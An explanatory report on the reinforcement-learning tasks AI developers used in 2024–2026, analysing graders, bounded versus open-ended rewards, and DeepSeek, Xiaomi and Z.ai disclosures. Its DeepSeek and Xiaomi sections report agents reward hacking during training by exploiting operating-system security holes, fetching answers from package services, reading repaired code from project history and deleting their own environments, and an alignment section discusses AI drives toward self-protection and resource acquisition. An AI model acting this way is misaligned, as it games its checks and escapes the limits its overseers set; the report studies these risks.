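# What tasks frontier AI developers trained their agents on, 2024–2026: bounded, checkable work or open-ended objectives

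## What a training environment is, and what makes a task bounded or open-ended

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Developers apply RL to language models that have already learned to predict text. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training material for them, the current wave of RL began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers. Since then, developers have added other kinds of work, much of it office work, and interest in longer tasks has grown.

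Some tasks are bounded, meaning they can be finished, as when a model fixes a bug. Others are open-ended, since a business can always earn more and a program can usually run a little faster. Developers can train a model on either kind, and the two plausibly teach different habits. Working out how much of each went into the models of 2024 to 2026 requires definitions, because people in the field use these terms loosely.

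### From a bug report to a weight update

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as the files, the settings and the state of a simulated application. A task is a prompt that sets an objective, plus a grader that determines whether or how far the model met it. They warn that neither word has a standard meaning. In older RL usage, the "environment" includes the reward and a "task" is only a starting state. The grader belongs in the definition of a task because an outsider can learn very little about what the training rewarded from the instruction alone.

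OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the usual format for a bug-fixing task, which comes from a benchmark built on real software projects. The model receives a bug report and access to the code, and it edits the files. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model does not see. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the repair and must now pass. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same rule as a training reward, giving 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise.

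An all-or-nothing reward gives every failed run the same score as a run that changed nothing, even if the failed run passed most of the tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, by a model that had not yet gone through the RL training the paper studies. In 84% of these runs the model broke nothing that had worked before, and the median run passed 86% of the tests for the new behaviour.

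A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, describes the model and the environment taking turns, starting with the model, until a termination condition ends the run. Reward functions then compute a number from the prompt, the model's output, the known answer and the state of the rollout. For the bug fix, the model might search the code, open a file, change four lines, run a test of its own and submit.

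A single score gives little information, so the trainer collects several attempts at the same task and compares them. In the simplest version, described in *ReSyn* (2026), a checker marks each attempt 0 or 1, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic of a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm applies that number to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produced in the attempt.

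If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every number is zero and the task does not change the model's weights, so the model stops learning from a bug once it always fixes it.

### Grader, ceiling, length

Tasks vary independently in how the grader computes the score, whether the score has a ceiling, and how long the work takes, but people tend to conflate these properties when they call tasks "verifiable" or "long-horizon".

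A score is verifiable if a program can compute it without judgment, as with unit tests. The subject of a task doesn't determine whether its score is verifiable. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on code repair where most of the examples lacked a working copy of the software to run tests in, so the developers based the reward on another language model's judgment of the quality of each repair.

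A task is bounded if its score has a ceiling, so that an agent can earn nothing more once the job is done. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, formally requires the checker to return 0 in the state where the attempt starts and 1 in a reference state where the job is complete. A checker that returns only those two values sets such a ceiling. An objective is open-ended if the score can keep rising with more effort or resources and no state counts as done.

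A task's length, or horizon, can mean the hours a skilled person would need, the hours the model runs, the number of actions it takes or the number of tokens it produces, so any stated length needs a unit. Length does not determine whether a task is bounded. On DeepSWE, the median run before training took 150 agent steps, yet every task was bounded. A model can also write one short program in one go and get a score with no upper limit.

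### A faster program under two rewards

Suppose a program takes 12 seconds to run, and three attempts to speed it up bring that down to 8, 6 and 3 seconds, which are speed-ups of 1.5x, 2x and 4x. One grader passes any attempt that reaches 2x, while another uses the speed-up itself as the score. Both use the same timings, and neither requires subjective judgment. The table shows each attempt's score under each grader, and how strongly GRPO would reinforce or discourage the attempt based on that score if these three attempts made up the group.

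| Result | Score, pass at 2x | Push | Score, proportional | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0 | −1.41 | 1.5 | −0.93 |
| 2x | 1 | +0.71 | 2 | −0.46 |
| 4x | 1 | +0.71 | 4 | +1.39 |

Under the pass mark, the attempt in the middle row, which doubles the speed, earns the same full reward as one that quadruples it. The proportional reward puts that attempt below the group's average of 2.5, so training makes the model less likely to repeat it.

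The difference between the two rewards grows as the model improves. Once every attempt reaches 2x, the pass mark gives them all the same score and produces no push. The proportional reward still produces one. Attempts at 3x, 4x and 8x yield exactly the same pushes as attempts at 1.5x, 2x and 4x, because dividing by the spread removes the scale. Speed has a physical limit, since no program can run in zero time, but the reward doesn't treat any speed as finished. As long as attempts differ in speed, training favors the faster ones.

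Researchers have used rewards of both sorts, mostly on kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) calculates the reward by dividing the baseline's running time by the new kernel's, gives incorrect kernels zero, and states no maximum. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), in which agents search for better kernels and archive every correct one, uses the average speed-up over several workloads. Its developers rejected another available score because it flattens out at high speed-ups. On one problem, the best line of kernels went from 6.25x to 27.36x over 270 steps, 76 of which left the speed-up unchanged or reduced it. A grader that passed everything above 2x would have given the 6.25x and 27.36x kernels the same score.

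Some tasks fall between the two because their reward rises with performance up to a cap. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 points for a kernel that compiles, 1.0 for correct output, and a speed bonus of 0.375 times the square of the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, capped at 1.5. A 1.5x speed-up earns a bonus of 0.13, 2x earns 0.375, and 4x or more earns the full 1.5. The designers regard the cap as a guard against unstable training, and it makes the task bounded on paper. But typical speed-ups during training stayed well below the cap, and in that range a faster kernel always earned more. The published formula is therefore not enough to tell whether a model came near the ceiling in training.

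The best direct comparison comes from Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, a project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their grader gives −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it is more than 5% faster than PyTorch's ordinary execution, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own optimizing compiler by more than 5%. (PyTorch is the standard software library for this work.) A kernel 6% faster than both and a kernel four times as fast get the same 3. The team also trained a version on the raw speed-up over the compiler:

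| Reward | Correct kernels | Kernels faster than the compiler | Average speed-up over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, top score at 5% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11x |
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25x |

The capped reward worked much better than the raw speed-up reward. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outliers and to the uneven difficulty of the problems, since a raw speed-up reward is largest where gains come easily. This is one comparison on one base model, and I would not generalize far from it, but it gives developers an engineering reason, apart from safety, to cap a score. The result is also evidence against inferring a model's behaviour directly from its reward. A 5% speed-up was enough for full marks, and the trained model's kernels still averaged more than twice the compiler's speed, though the evaluation took the fastest kernel from each run.

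### Four tasks sorted

| Task | How the grader computes the score | Ceiling | Usual length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math answer | Program compares it with a known answer | Correct answer | One response | Bounded |
| Bug fix | Program runs tests | All tests pass | Often a hundred steps or more | Bounded |
| Research report with a rubric | Model judges it against written criteria | Full marks on each criterion | Many searches, then one text | Bounded |
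| Simulated business | Program reads the final balance | None | Months of simulated time | Open-ended |

The research report task in the table is bounded because its rubric sets a maximum score, even though research has no natural end and grading a report takes judgment. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to search for sources and write reports, and a judge model awards 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The grader multiplies each mark by the criterion's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the positive weights. A report that satisfies every positive criterion and triggers no negative one gets the maximum score of 1, which further research cannot raise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses marks from 0 to 4 and divides by 4, so each criterion also has a maximum. A developer's mention of training on "deep research" therefore doesn't alone show that the objective was open-ended. It would be open-ended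 if the judge ranked each report against the others with no top mark, since a better report would always be possible.

Simulated businesses are the opposite case, because a program can score them easily but no result counts as enough. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a model in charge of a vending machine and scores its net worth at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version counts the money in the account after one simulated year. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, but a model that made $70,000 would score higher still. *AutoVend* (2026) prompts the model each simulated day to keep running the business "to maximize your net assets". *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the model a software company with $1 million and grades it on the cash it holds after 500 days. Only three of the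 models tested finished with more than the starting sum, and none beat a simple rule-based program.

All of these are evaluations. A developer could train on such a simulation, but the test's existence is not evidence that any developer did.

A score computed by a program can still depend on a model's judgment. Adding up cash takes no judgment, but in the vending-machine tests a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues point out that such a supplier may reward promises no real one would believe. The balance is then only as trustworthy as the model playing the supplier. For this reason, Chen and colleagues' own simulation relies almost entirely on fixed rules.

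### What a time limit does

Rollouts are limited in length, whatever their objective. *PhoneWorld* (2026), which builds practice versions of phone apps, defines a task as a goal, a starting state, a maximum number of interactions and a checker. Dai and colleagues cut training rollouts off at 150 turns and about 131,000 tokens. A model that reaches the limit on a bug fix without submitting anything gets zero, however close it was. The SWE-Master team dealt with this by forcing a submission from every run.

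A limit on a model's effort doesn't cap its score. A model that fixes its assigned bug by turn 40 of 150 can earn no more reward in the remaining turns. A model rewarded in proportion to the speed-up it achieves can keep earning more, so training favours attempts that make good use of every turn up to the cutoff. A business simulation with a fixed last day therefore still counts as an open-ended objective, although its consequences stop on a known date.

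The unit used to limit a task also matters. AutoVend runs for 180 simulated days and CEO-Bench for 500, but CEO-Bench allows the model unlimited turns within each simulated week. The number of days limits how long the company runs, but not how much analysis the model can do before each decision. Trainers would need a second limit, on tokens or computing time, to bound that. A limit of "500 days" therefore can't be compared with one of "150 turns", and if developers report only one of these figures, readers have to guess the other.

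### Ninety short tasks and ten long ones

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 tasks, and the model produces 20,000 tokens on each of 90 short tasks and 500,000 on each of ten long ones. Long tasks make up 10% of the mix by count but about 74% by tokens, because they use 5 million tokens and the short ones use 1.8 million. The developer could truthfully describe its training as mostly short tasks or mostly long ones, depending on whether it counts tasks or tokens.

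The share of long tasks changes again if we count environments. Barber and Denain found that one simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. If the ninety short tasks all run in one spreadsheet program and each of the ten long tasks has its own code repository, long tasks account for ten of the eleven environments, or 91%.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 used 128 prompts in each batch of its code-repair training, with 16 attempts per prompt and up to 98,304 tokens per attempt, so one batch can be counted as 128 prompts, 2,048 attempts or up to about 201 million tokens. Its developers excluded from the update any prompt on which no attempt scored above 0.5, so a list of the training prompts would overstate how many the model learned from.

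How much each kind of task changed a model's weights depends on the training algorithm. In the formulas that Li and colleagues give, GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so two attempts at one task weigh the same even if one is 25 times as long. A later variant, DAPO, pools the tokens of all the attempts at a task, so the longer attempt weighs 25 times as much. Both formulas, as written, then average over tasks. If ten tasks in a hundred had attempts 25 times as long as the rest, those ten would carry roughly a tenth of the update under either formula, but about 74% if a trainer pooled tokens across the whole batch. These shares don't show whether the tasks have ceilings, since the ten long tasks could all be bug fixes.

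### Why alignment researchers ask

The worry behind the question is older than language models. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract this, even if their goals look harmless, because more resources help with most goals and being switched off hinders them. This reasoning applies most strongly to a system pursuing a score with no upper limit, since more money, computing power or running time can always help raise it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, contrasted such an open-ended system with one that carries out short-term goals its users pick. The companion entry *Task AGI* says the second kind is attractive because a limited task can be completed within a limited region of space and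 time and with limited effort. Once the task is complete, the system has less reason to acquire resources or keep running.

*Task goal*, an entry in the same collection, contains a good objection. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets full credit for a full cauldron and nothing extra for an overflowing one. If it maximizes its expected credit, it may still never stop, because it can't be entirely certain that the cauldron is full and each extra bucket makes that slightly more likely. The entry's remedy is a system that stops once it reaches a set threshold, such as a 95% chance that the cauldron is at least 90% full. A model fixing a bug could also keep working indefinitely, because it never sees the tests and could always check its work once more. However, both the argument and the objection concern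 systems that maximize a goal, and RL strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well rather than simply making the grader's score the model's goal. On DeepSWE, at least, the median run fell from 150 steps to 98 after RL on coding tasks.

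## DeepSeek: an itemized list of agent tasks

In December 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its trained models, published *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a new model. The report lists 85,267 agent tasks used to train the model, in four categories. Agent tasks are work that a model does with tools, over several steps. The percentages below are calculated from DeepSeek's counts.

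| Category | Tasks | Share | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Synthesized |
| Code | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Extracted |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Extracted |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthesized | Synthesized |

A "real" environment has working tools, such as an actual web search service. "Extracted" instructions came from the Internet, and models wrote the synthesized ones. According to DeepSeek, the instructions did not come from actual user interactions.

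The report's introduction summarizes this as more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but only the 4,417 general tasks ran in those environments. DeepSeek says the code tasks had tens of thousands of their own. If each code task had a separate environment, code accounted for 29% of the tasks but about 93% of the environments, not counting the search and notebook tools that many tasks shared.

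### Bug fixes with a known answer

DeepSeek built its code tasks from millions of pairs on GitHub, each linking a reported problem to a pull request, a proposed code change to address it. It filtered these with fixed rules and language models, keeping pairs that had a reasonable description, a matching fix and tests. An agent then tried to get each project running by installing its packages, resolving its dependencies and executing its tests.

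DeepSeek kept an environment only if applying the known repair made at least one failing test pass and didn't make any passing test fail. Suppose a project has 200 tests, three of which fail because of the bug. If the repair makes those three pass and the other 197 still pass, DeepSeek keeps the environment. If all three still fail, either the tests can't detect the repair or the installation is broken. If one of the 197 now fails, the grader would penalize a correct answer.

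The trial shows that at least one repair can earn full marks, but not that every correct repair would, since the tests may check for details specific to the original one.

### Questions that several models got wrong

For the search tasks, DeepSeek sampled obscure people, places and things from large collections of web pages. One agent researched each of them with search tools and turned its findings into a question and an answer. DeepSeek could adjust the depth and breadth of this research to make questions that took more steps to answer. Several other agents, which used different system prompts or different versions of the model, then tried to answer each question. A final agent used search to check all the answers in several passes. DeepSeek kept a question only if the first agent's answer was correct and all the others were wrong.

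This filter selects for difficulty, whereas the trial of a code environment establishes that a solution exists. The model learns nothing about correctness from a question it never answers correctly, so the method works only if the model being trained sometimes succeeds where the earlier agents failed. DeepSeek does not report how many agents tried each question or the success rate in training.

Judgment is also involved before grading. A program can compare the model's answer with the reference answer, but the comparison relies on another model's judgment that the reference was correct.

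DeepSeek also added search tasks from its older training data for helpfulness, choosing those where search measurably helped. A language model scores the responses against rubrics covering several aspects of quality. The report gives no number for these tasks and leaves unclear whether the 50,275 includes them, so readers can't calculate what share of the search training had verifiable rewards.

### A trip that is easy to check

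For the general tasks, an agent built everything, starting from a category such as travel planning:

1. It collected or generated data and stored them in a database.
2. It wrote tools for looking things up in that database.
3. It wrote a simple task and two Python programs, one to solve the task and one to check a solution. The solving program could call the tools and reason over the results, but it could not read the database directly, so a successful solution showed that the tools were sufficient.
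4. If the checker rejected the solution, the agent revised either program until the solution passed. It then made the task harder, updated both programs and added tools where necessary.

DeepSeek ran RL on the results and kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. DeepSeek describes them as hard to solve but easy to verify.

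In the published example, the model must plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and everything must be in the city where the traveller stays that day. On the second day, if the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must together cost less than 350 yuan and have at least 4.0 stars each, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. The model has 14 functions for looking up things like hotels, transport and weather, and one for submitting the plan.

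If the database holds ten cities, each with ten hotels, ten attractions and twenty restaurants, there are 38,000 ways to fill a day in one city and about 40 quadrillion possible three-day plans. Checking a plan takes a few dozen comparisons.

The number of plans overstates the difficulty, though. Everything on a given day must be in that day's city, and each day has a different city, so no hotel or restaurant could repeat anyway. The budget rule affects only the second day. A careful planner could therefore plan the days one at a time. Much of the work is looking up the facts and keeping track of every condition.

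The general tasks were hard for the models of late 2025. On a random sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had synthesized the tasks, succeeded in 12% of single attempts. GPT-5-Thinking, the best of the three closed models compared, succeeded in 62%.

By this description, any trip that meets the conditions gets full marks, and a cheaper or more pleasant one gets no more. The same agent writes both the solution and the checker and may change either to make them agree, so their agreement doesn't establish that the checker covers everything in the instruction. If the checker didn't check star ratings, a plan with a badly rated restaurant would pass, and training would reinforce such plans.

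The report covers the 5,908 code-interpreter tasks in only two sentences. They are problems in mathematics, logic and data science that require the model to use a Jupyter notebook, a program for running code piece by piece.

### All four categories appear to be bounded

DeepSeek scored reasoning and agent tasks using fixed rules for judging the outcome, a length penalty, and a reward for language consistency. The classification below uses the definitions from the previous section and is not DeepSeek's own.

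| Category | How the grader computes the score | What earns full marks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Comparison with a reference answer, or a model with a rubric | Correct answer, or top marks on the rubric | Bounded |
| Code | Tests | The bug is gone and nothing else broke | Bounded |
| Code interpreter | Fixed rules, without further detail | Correct answer | Probably bounded |
| General | Program that checks the conditions | Every condition holds | Bounded |

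Some of this is inference. DeepSeek doesn't publish the scale of its search rubrics, so their scores may not have a maximum. The report gives no figures by category for length, the third property. The model could handle at most 128,000 tokens at a time, which presumably also limited the length of a single training attempt.

Under the length penalty, successes that use fewer tokens score higher, other things being equal. Training therefore keeps changing the model after it has mastered a task, which a pure pass-fail reward would not do, but it pushes the model towards finishing sooner.

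### What the 59% is a share of

The 59% share for search covers only the agent tasks in the table. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes RL on mathematics, programming problems and logical reasoning without tools, as well as writing and general question-answering, but gives no counts for these. If they added another 85,000 prompts, search would make up about 29% of the total. The RL stage of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant, used only reasoning data.

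The table also doesn't show how many times the model attempted each task or how much computing power each category used. The final stage ran for thousands of steps, and DeepSeek could have trained on the tasks in one category many times and those in another only once.

Even if all tasks were used equally often, some would influence the model more than others. DeepSeek's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the model fixes a bug in two of eight attempts, and leaving the length penalty aside, each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the absolute values add up to 3.0. If it fixes the bug in seven of eight attempts, the total is only 1.75. Tasks that the model solves about half the time therefore affect the weights most, and the set of such tasks changes as the model improves.

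An experiment by DeepSeek gives another reason not to treat each category's share of the tasks as its weight in training. DeepSeek ran RL on the synthesized general tasks alone and saw substantial gains on three tool-use benchmarks. An earlier model, whose RL had used only search and code environments, showed no improvement on those benchmarks. Models seem to have learned something from the smallest category in the table, with 5% of the tasks, that they did not learn from the two largest, with 88% between them.

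DeepSeek puts its total RL budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. Elsewhere, its report gives the same figure for all of post-training, which is consistent because post-training includes RL. RL had become a large expense, but the report doesn't separate spending on agent tasks from the rest of the RL budget.

### From one mixture to many teachers

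By June 2026 DeepSeek had changed how it used its tasks to train the final model. For V3.2, it had used RL to train a specialist model in each of several domains, used the specialists to generate examples for training a general model, and then trained the general model in a final round of RL on a mix of reasoning, agent and other tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview of two new models for which DeepSeek still trained specialists but replaced the final round of RL entirely with on-policy distillation.

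In this method the general model, the student, attempts a task itself. At each token, the training software compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with those of a specialist, the teacher, and adjusts the student to bring them closer. It measures the gap with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a coding agent can either run the tests or submit its work, and the teacher assigns a 90% probability to running the tests while the student assigns 50%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the two agree. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and added up their divergences, weighting each by the teacher's importance.

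No grader scores the student's work at this stage. The student learns behavior that the teachers acquired through RL, so whether the objectives were bounded depends on the teachers' tasks. The weight given to each teacher now matters as well as the task counts, and DeepSeek publishes neither.

DeepSeek trained the specialists using rule-based checks and test cases where these could verify the work. For work that is hard to verify, it used rubrics. The model being trained also acted as the judge, and it learned to do the tasks and judge them at the same time. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but its description of the method includes no measurements to support this. A model that grades its own kind of output could also miss the kinds of errors it makes.

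DeepSeek collected about 200 coding tasks, with code repositories and rubrics, from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30. It used those 30 to evaluate the model, and the report doesn't describe them as training material.

### Building tasks from failures

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the post-training gains in a model it launched in September 2026 to better tasks and environments rather than new algorithms. The model's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two pipelines that both draw on real use, unlike the agent tasks for V3.2.

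The first pipeline produces general agent tasks. DeepSeek encouraged employees and outside partners to use its model in their routine work and, if they wished, to send back their sessions and comments. It then built imitations of the software that appeared in those sessions, with the same input formats, outputs and restrictions. It also turned failures that employees reported into new environments. For example, if the model had tried to reschedule a delivery and entered the date in a format that the order system rejects, the pipeline would rebuild the order system, the user's messages and the conditions of the failure, so that the model could practise that case as a task it can finish.

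The second pipeline makes coding tasks from popular public repositories and from sessions in which the work was complex or the model did badly. An agent first determines whether a project runs in an isolated container and whether a program can check the results. If so, it picks a starting point in the project's history or in the session, designs several demanding changes, and specifies what must start working and what must not break. Another agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task while an inspector looks for errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and adjusts any requirement that is too easy or too hard, and the task goes back for another inspection.

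People had already reported and repaired the bugs used for V3.2. Here agents invent the changes, so DeepSeek can make far more tasks from one repository, but it has no human repair to confirm that each task makes sense. The inspector partly replaces that confirmation. It also independently compares the checker with the instruction, a step the trip planner lacked. Because the first agent screens out projects that a program can't check, the pipeline selects for work whose success can be tested automatically.

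Such a test doesn't stop an agent from using unintended methods. DeepSeek's system was designed to produce finite, checkable tasks, but having a maximum score evidently didn't remove the incentive to take shortcuts. DeepSeek says it frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during RL. Some exploited recently disclosed security holes in the operating system, and some got answers from the services that supply software packages. Others wrecked their own environments by deleting essential programs or the whole file system, which DeepSeek attributes partly to accident. It responded by tightening restrictions and counting a crash as a failed attempt.

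### No more task counts, and two rewards without a stated ceiling

Neither of the 2026 reports includes a table like the earlier one of 85,267 tasks. Instead, they give the number of simultaneous sandboxes (isolated computers in which agents work) on the computing platform, which is hundreds of thousands per cluster for V4 and millions for V4.1-Flash. The number of tasks can't be calculated from those figures, because RL runs several attempts at each task and DeepSeek's evaluations use the same platform.

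A new table would also be less informative than the old one, because a count of the available tasks would not show in what proportions the model learned from them. In V4.1-Flash's training, short attempts finished sooner and initially crowded out long ones, so DeepSeek limited how many attempts from each dataset could run at once and could discard some of the early, short ones. The final distillation drew on more than 40 teachers, and DeepSeek could change the teachers and the mix of datasets while it was running.

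Most of the rewards that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes still look bounded. Even the penalty for using more reasoning tokens is capped. The report also describes attempts long enough to need a context of one million tokens, about eight times V3.2's limit, but the added length doesn't change the bounds on the rewards.

Two rewards are harder to classify. DeepSeek trains a model to construct tasks and rewards it for their difficulty and correctness. Since someone can always write a harder task, this could be an open-ended objective. Whether it is depends on how DeepSeek measures difficulty, which it doesn't publish. If difficulty is the share of attempts that fail, it can't exceed 100%. The reward might also be highest for tasks of medium difficulty, which would fit with the coding pipeline's practice of easing requirements that are too hard.

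The other case is an experiment with teams in which a lead agent assigns work to others. The reward combines performance on the task with a bonus for delegating and communicating, minus a penalty for delay. DeepSeek doesn't give the formula for the bonus. If the bonus grew with every message, agents could raise their score by sending more messages. The penalty might not stop them, because it covers only the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another, and side conversations could fall outside that chain. Capping the bonus would remove the problem. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary. It tested the teams on software projects with deadlines of up to 20 hours of running time, but doesn't say how long the training attempts were.

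## Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta: what other open-weight reports disclose

In January 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, which describes a model whose weights anyone can download. Xiaomi reports about 320,000 agent tasks, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek, and lists them in almost the same format. The shares below are calculated from Xiaomi's rounded counts.

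| Category | Tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90,000 | 28% | Real | Real |
| Code | 30,000 | 9% | Real | Synthesized |
| Search | 150,000 | 47% | Real | Synthesized |
| General | 50,000 | 16% | Synthesized | Synthesized |

Search is the largest category at both Xiaomi and DeepSeek, but it makes up a smaller share of Xiaomi's list, and general tasks make up a larger share (16%, against DeepSeek's 5%).

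A month later, Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, described how it trained its own open-weight model. Neither company's account is evidence about what Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or Meta trained their models on, although all four have also released model weights.

### What Xiaomi's graders checked

Xiaomi built most of its code tasks from problems reported on GitHub. Unit tests determine the agent's reward. The agent has only three tools, for running a command, replacing text in a file and finishing. Xiaomi prescribed no procedure so that the model could discover its own. An automated system successfully installed 70% of the projects, so the tasks favour software that can be set up automatically.

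Xiaomi also turned questions from the programming help sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange into about 30,000 command-line tasks with tests. These are probably the 30,000 code tasks with synthesized prompts in the table, since both the number and description match. Xiaomi later dropped some tasks that seemed too simple or had seemingly unreliable tests, judging by the model's success rate, so the model may have trained on fewer.

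The table has no row for web development. Xiaomi collected well-made web pages, inferred a request that could have produced each one, and used those requests to generate more. The grader opens the model's page in a browser, records a video and has a vision model judge how the page looks and whether it works. Xiaomi doesn't disclose the number of these tasks or the scoring scale.

For search tasks, software writes questions by starting from one subject and working outward through a network of facts. For example, a question might ask what year a bridge opened, but identify the bridge only as one designed by the teacher of a certain museum's architect. Each added link requires more searching, and vaguer descriptions make the links harder to find. The answer can still be a single year, which is easy to check.

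Xiaomi's general tasks outside search take place in simulated applications. Some steps explicitly depend on earlier ones, such as looking up a customer's number before retrieving their orders. Others depend on something the agent has to infer, such as whether an order has already left the warehouse. Xiaomi doesn't explain how it graded these tasks.

At least the first three rows of the table are bounded tasks, because they have tests or search answers to check against. The general tasks and the web pages probably are too, but without the scoring rules we can only infer this. Xiaomi describes no task that rewards continuing improvement, such as making a program faster and faster. It set a separate length limit for each source of tasks but did not publish the limits. The model can handle about 256,000 tokens at a time.

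As at DeepSeek, models cheated even on tasks with a clear end point. Some of the software images that researchers use for bug-fixing tasks still contained the project's later, repaired version, so a model could look up the answer in the project's history. In an RL experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Xiaomi tracked such attempts by counting commands that search the history. It then cleaned its own training images and says that its final model does not cheat this way.

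### The largest category may not have had the most RL

Xiaomi trained specialist models for different domains and then used them as teachers for one general model, much as DeepSeek did later in 2026. It reports which kind of training produced the best teacher for each benchmark. The best teacher for SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, was a specialist trained with RL that solved 74.2% of the problems. The best teacher for BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, had learned by imitating worked examples and scored 51.7%.

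Xiaomi may have run RL on search tasks as well and obtained a weaker model. It may also have used many of the 150,000 search tasks to produce examples for the model to imitate. So although search tasks make up 47% of the list, they may not have taken up nearly half of the agent RL.

The general model's last stage also differed from DeepSeek's, because the graders still had a say. For each token, Xiaomi calculates

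*push = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) + α × (advantage from the outcome reward)*

where α sets the weight of the outcome. Take a coding agent that submits its work without running the tests first. If the teacher gives that step a probability of 10% and the student 50%, the first term is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, which discourages it. But if the submission passes, and only two of the eight attempts at the task do, the outcome's advantage under GRPO is +1.73. With α at 1 the total is +0.12, and training slightly reinforces a step that the teacher would rarely take. Xiaomi does not publish α, so the relative influence of teachers and graders on the finished model is unknown.

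### Practice at coding improved other skills

Xiaomi trained its coding agent with RL in about 120,000 environments and found that performance also rose on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. It concludes that such training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". Xiaomi shows the gains outside coding only in a chart and doesn't state their size in the text. For coding, it reports that the general model solved 67.8% of SWE-bench Verified before learning from the teacher models and 73.4% afterwards, compared with 74.2% for the RL specialist.

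The chart follows one model as it trains more on coding. Xiaomi reports no comparison with a model that used the same computing power to train on something else, such as search. Coding may therefore be especially good training, or any long task involving tools might have had the same effect.

DeepSeek's experience suggests the opposite, since RL on search and code alone had not improved an earlier model's results on tool-use benchmarks. Both results may be right, because the two companies started from different models and used different tasks and tests. Given both results, it is hard to predict a model's abilities from its list of training tasks.

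Xiaomi measured how well the model did, but not habits such as stopping when a job is done. If skills can spread from coding to other work, habits might too, and a model trained mainly on bug fixes could tend to finish and stop even on jobs that have no natural end.

### GLM-5: tests, answers and slides

Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), written with Tsinghua University, describes three rounds of RL, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. A specialist model for making slides had its own RL training. The class given for each domain in the table is inferred from its grader.

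| Domain | Number disclosed | Grader | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, science, programming, reasoning with tools | Roughly equal shares | Program or judge model, right or wrong | Bounded |
| Software engineering | Over 10,000 environments | Tests | Bounded |
| Command-line tasks | Thousands of environments | Tests | Bounded |
| Web search | None | Presumably a reference answer | Bounded |
| Slides | None | Rules for code, layout and appearance | Probably bounded |
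| Writing, translation, role-play and similar | None | Rules and reward models | Unclear |

These counts are too incomplete to calculate shares from. Even complete counts would not give the proportions used in training, because Z.ai's software adjusted how often it drew on each kind of agent task during the run.

Z.ai's software tasks include bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The hidden tests for a new feature may require a function name or output format missing from the original request, so Z.ai added these requirements to its instructions, which reduces the risk that a good solution fails.

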